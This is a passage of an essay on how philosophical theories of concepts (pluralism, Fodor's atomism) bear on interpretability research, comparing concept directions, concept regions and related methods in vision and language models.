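Others would divide concepts differently. In *Splitting Concepts*, Piccinini and Scott (2006) give two arguments that we may need different representations, processed independently. One is that they may be needed to explain different phenomena, and the other is that they may be needed to explain how people respond to different kinds of category. They leave the soundness of both arguments to future research. Gualtiero Piccinini's *Two Kinds of Concept* separates implicit concepts from explicit ones. Implicit concepts resemble prototypes but may include some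 causal information. Explicit concepts can also include definitions and the grammatical information that language requires. This division differs from Machery's because the same implicit concept can include both statistical and causal information. Weiskopf doubts that the boundary lies between named and unnamed categories, since people show typicality effects for both.

Bloch-Mullins questions the assumption, shared by all these views, that people use similarity and causal knowledge separately. In her model, causal knowledge determines which features count in a comparison, and similarity determines how far the causal knowledge applies. If a single process uses both, there is much less reason to divide concepts into kinds or parts. But the model is only a sketch, and she doesn't claim that the experiments she discusses prove it.

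### A symbol with information attached

Jerry Fodor's atomism avoids the choice between one concept and many by excluding all information about the category from the concept. On this view, a person's concept of dogs is a mental symbol with no parts. It is about dogs because a causal or lawlike relation connects it to them, not because of anything the person believes. Someone could therefore have the concept without being able to recognise a dog.

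Critics object that such a symbol can't explain how anyone sorts things. In *Why Concepts Should Not Be Pluralized or Eliminated*, Kwong (2014) answers that atomists can also explain this with prototypes, exemplars and theories, provided they treat them as information attached to the symbol. In his retelling of Amira's story, she acquires one symbol for cats and then stores her memories, statistics and causal beliefs under it. She has a single concept of cats and uses different parts of the attached information on different occasions.

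This answers the objection, but only the attached information now explains how Amira sorts cats, and that information is what Machery means by a concept. Machery also denies that philosophers like Fodor are competing with psychologists, since philosophers ask what makes it possible to think about triangles at all, and psychologists ask how people categorise and reason about them.

The symbol does explain how many pieces of information can all be about cats. Pluralists must also explain this, and Weiskopf suggests that links in memory mark Amira's separate concepts as concepts of the same thing. It is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish several bodies of information linked in this way from several attached to one symbol.

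### What "the concept of stripes" might mean in a network

If Machery's caution applies to networks, two studies of "the concept of stripes" may be about different things. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to a zebra's stripes and another that responds to a tiger's. The striped examples are a zebra at (4, 0) and a tiger at (0, 4), and the plain examples are two horses at (0, 0). The difference between the striped and plain means points along (1, 1). With the threshold at the midpoint, a photograph counts as striped if its two activations add up to more than 2. A concept activation region based on the same examples, with similarity exp(−distance²), consists of points near the zebra or the tiger. The direction classifies a new photograph at (1.5, 1.5) as striped, since 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, but the region classifies it as plain, because it is closer to the horses than to either striped animal.

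The choice of definition also affects what we conclude about the network's decisions. Suppose the "zebra" score is the first activation minus the second. A small step along (1, 1) raises both activations equally and leaves the zebra's score at 4, so TCAV would find no sensitivity to stripes. But if we move the zebra out of the striped region to where the horses are, its score falls from 4 to 0.

This doesn't yet show that the network has two concepts of stripes. Machery thinks of a prototype and a theory as separate bodies of information in a person's memory, whereas the direction and the region are two descriptions that an analyst fits to the same activations, and one may be a poor description. Removing the direction (1, 1) from the activations could help to decide. The zebra then moves to (2, −2) and the tiger to (−2, 2), while the horses stay at (0, 0). A region fitted to the new positions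 still separates striped animals from plain ones, so the layer contains information about stripes that the direction does not capture.

A pluralist would ask researchers to report which structure they measured and for what purpose. For example, tests by Pahde and colleagues suggest that a trained classifier's direction is better for finding timestamps in photographs, while the difference of means is better for predicting how adding a timestamp changes the activations. There is no single answer to which vector represents the timestamp.

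For an atomist, the shape of the region matters less than whether some state of the network carries information about stripes. That is a weak condition, since a probe can often find information that the network never uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also require a representation to have the function of encoding information about something external and thereby driving appropriate behaviour. They describe how the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann made a similar point about the supposed beliefs of language models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then tested whether changing the activations that seemed to represent truth also changed the models' outputs.

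Even a state that the network uses may represent something that accompanies stripes in the photographs, such as dry grass. One popular technique repeatedly trains a linear probe for a property and removes the direction the probe finds. Williams and colleagues cite an argument by Jacqueline Harding that this technique can't be used to distinguish a state that represents the property from one that represents something that accompanies it.

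### How far the definitions agree

When researchers apply more than one definition to the same concept in the same network, the results sometimes agree and sometimes differ greatly. Wenkmann and Garreau reported that different ways of fitting a concept vector tend to give very similar vectors, but those methods all define a concept as a direction. The large differences came from comparing measures of different things. For the bird attributes, region-based scores correlated with human annotations much more closely than TCAV scores did, and arched eyebrows looked far more important when measured with TCAV than when measured by editing the photographs.

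In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used two Gemma language models to compare many methods for detecting concepts in text and steering the models' writing towards them. The difference of means was among the best at detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the writing better than any method that changed the activations. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks.

One concept can also have several directions. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in language models that controls whether they refuse a request. Barez and colleagues warn that other structures may also represent refusal. In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions and cones of directions that also control refusal.

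Most of these studies compare each method with human labels or some other target, rather than with the other methods, so they don't show how often two methods disagree about the same photograph. Two probes that each classify 90% of photographs correctly could agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of them. Correlations across whole classes, such as those for the bird attributes, show even less about single photographs.

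### The case for one broad definition

In their review, Barez and colleagues keep the word "concept" and define it broadly as a distinct, reusable unit of information that we can identify in different contexts. The financial meaning of "bank" is an example. We may need the rest of a sentence to distinguish it from a river bank, but the meaning stays much the same across sentences. People need not have a word for a concept or even be able to understand it. The review defines a feature separately, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects the behaviour associated with it.

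With these two definitions, a direction and a region can both be candidate features for stripes, and we don't have to say that the network has two concepts if they give different results. A general term also lets researchers ask the same questions about any concept, such as which layers encode it and whether it affects the network's answers. Weiskopf defends the word "concept" in psychology for a similar reason.

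The definition of a concept is so broad that it does not clearly exclude having an odd number of green pixels, a property we can identify in photographs. The definition of a feature probably does exclude it, since a network's answers are unlikely to depend on it. The review is also inconsistent about concepts that people can't interpret. It counts them as concepts, but in one place it uses "feature" only for representations of concepts that people can interpret.

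Taylor and Vickers propose "selective eliminativism", the view that whether to eliminate a term depends on the context of the discussion. A survey of explanation methods may need a general word like "concept", while a paper that compares a direction with a region could avoid confusion by naming the two structures.

According to Williams and colleagues, "feature" is similarly ambiguous. Researchers use it both for something inside a model, such as a direction, and for what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Two researchers could agree that a model represents stripes, which is a claim about content, and still disagree about whether the vehicle is a direction or a region.

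Williams and colleagues also want researchers to state whether they expect a network to have one correct decomposition into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without treating any of these levels as the only real one. If the same is true of networks, a larger dictionary that splits one unit into three may just describe the network in more detail, and the split need not mean that the method has failed. On this view, the best decomposition depends on the researcher's purpose, but some are still better than others because they make it easier to predict and change what the network does.
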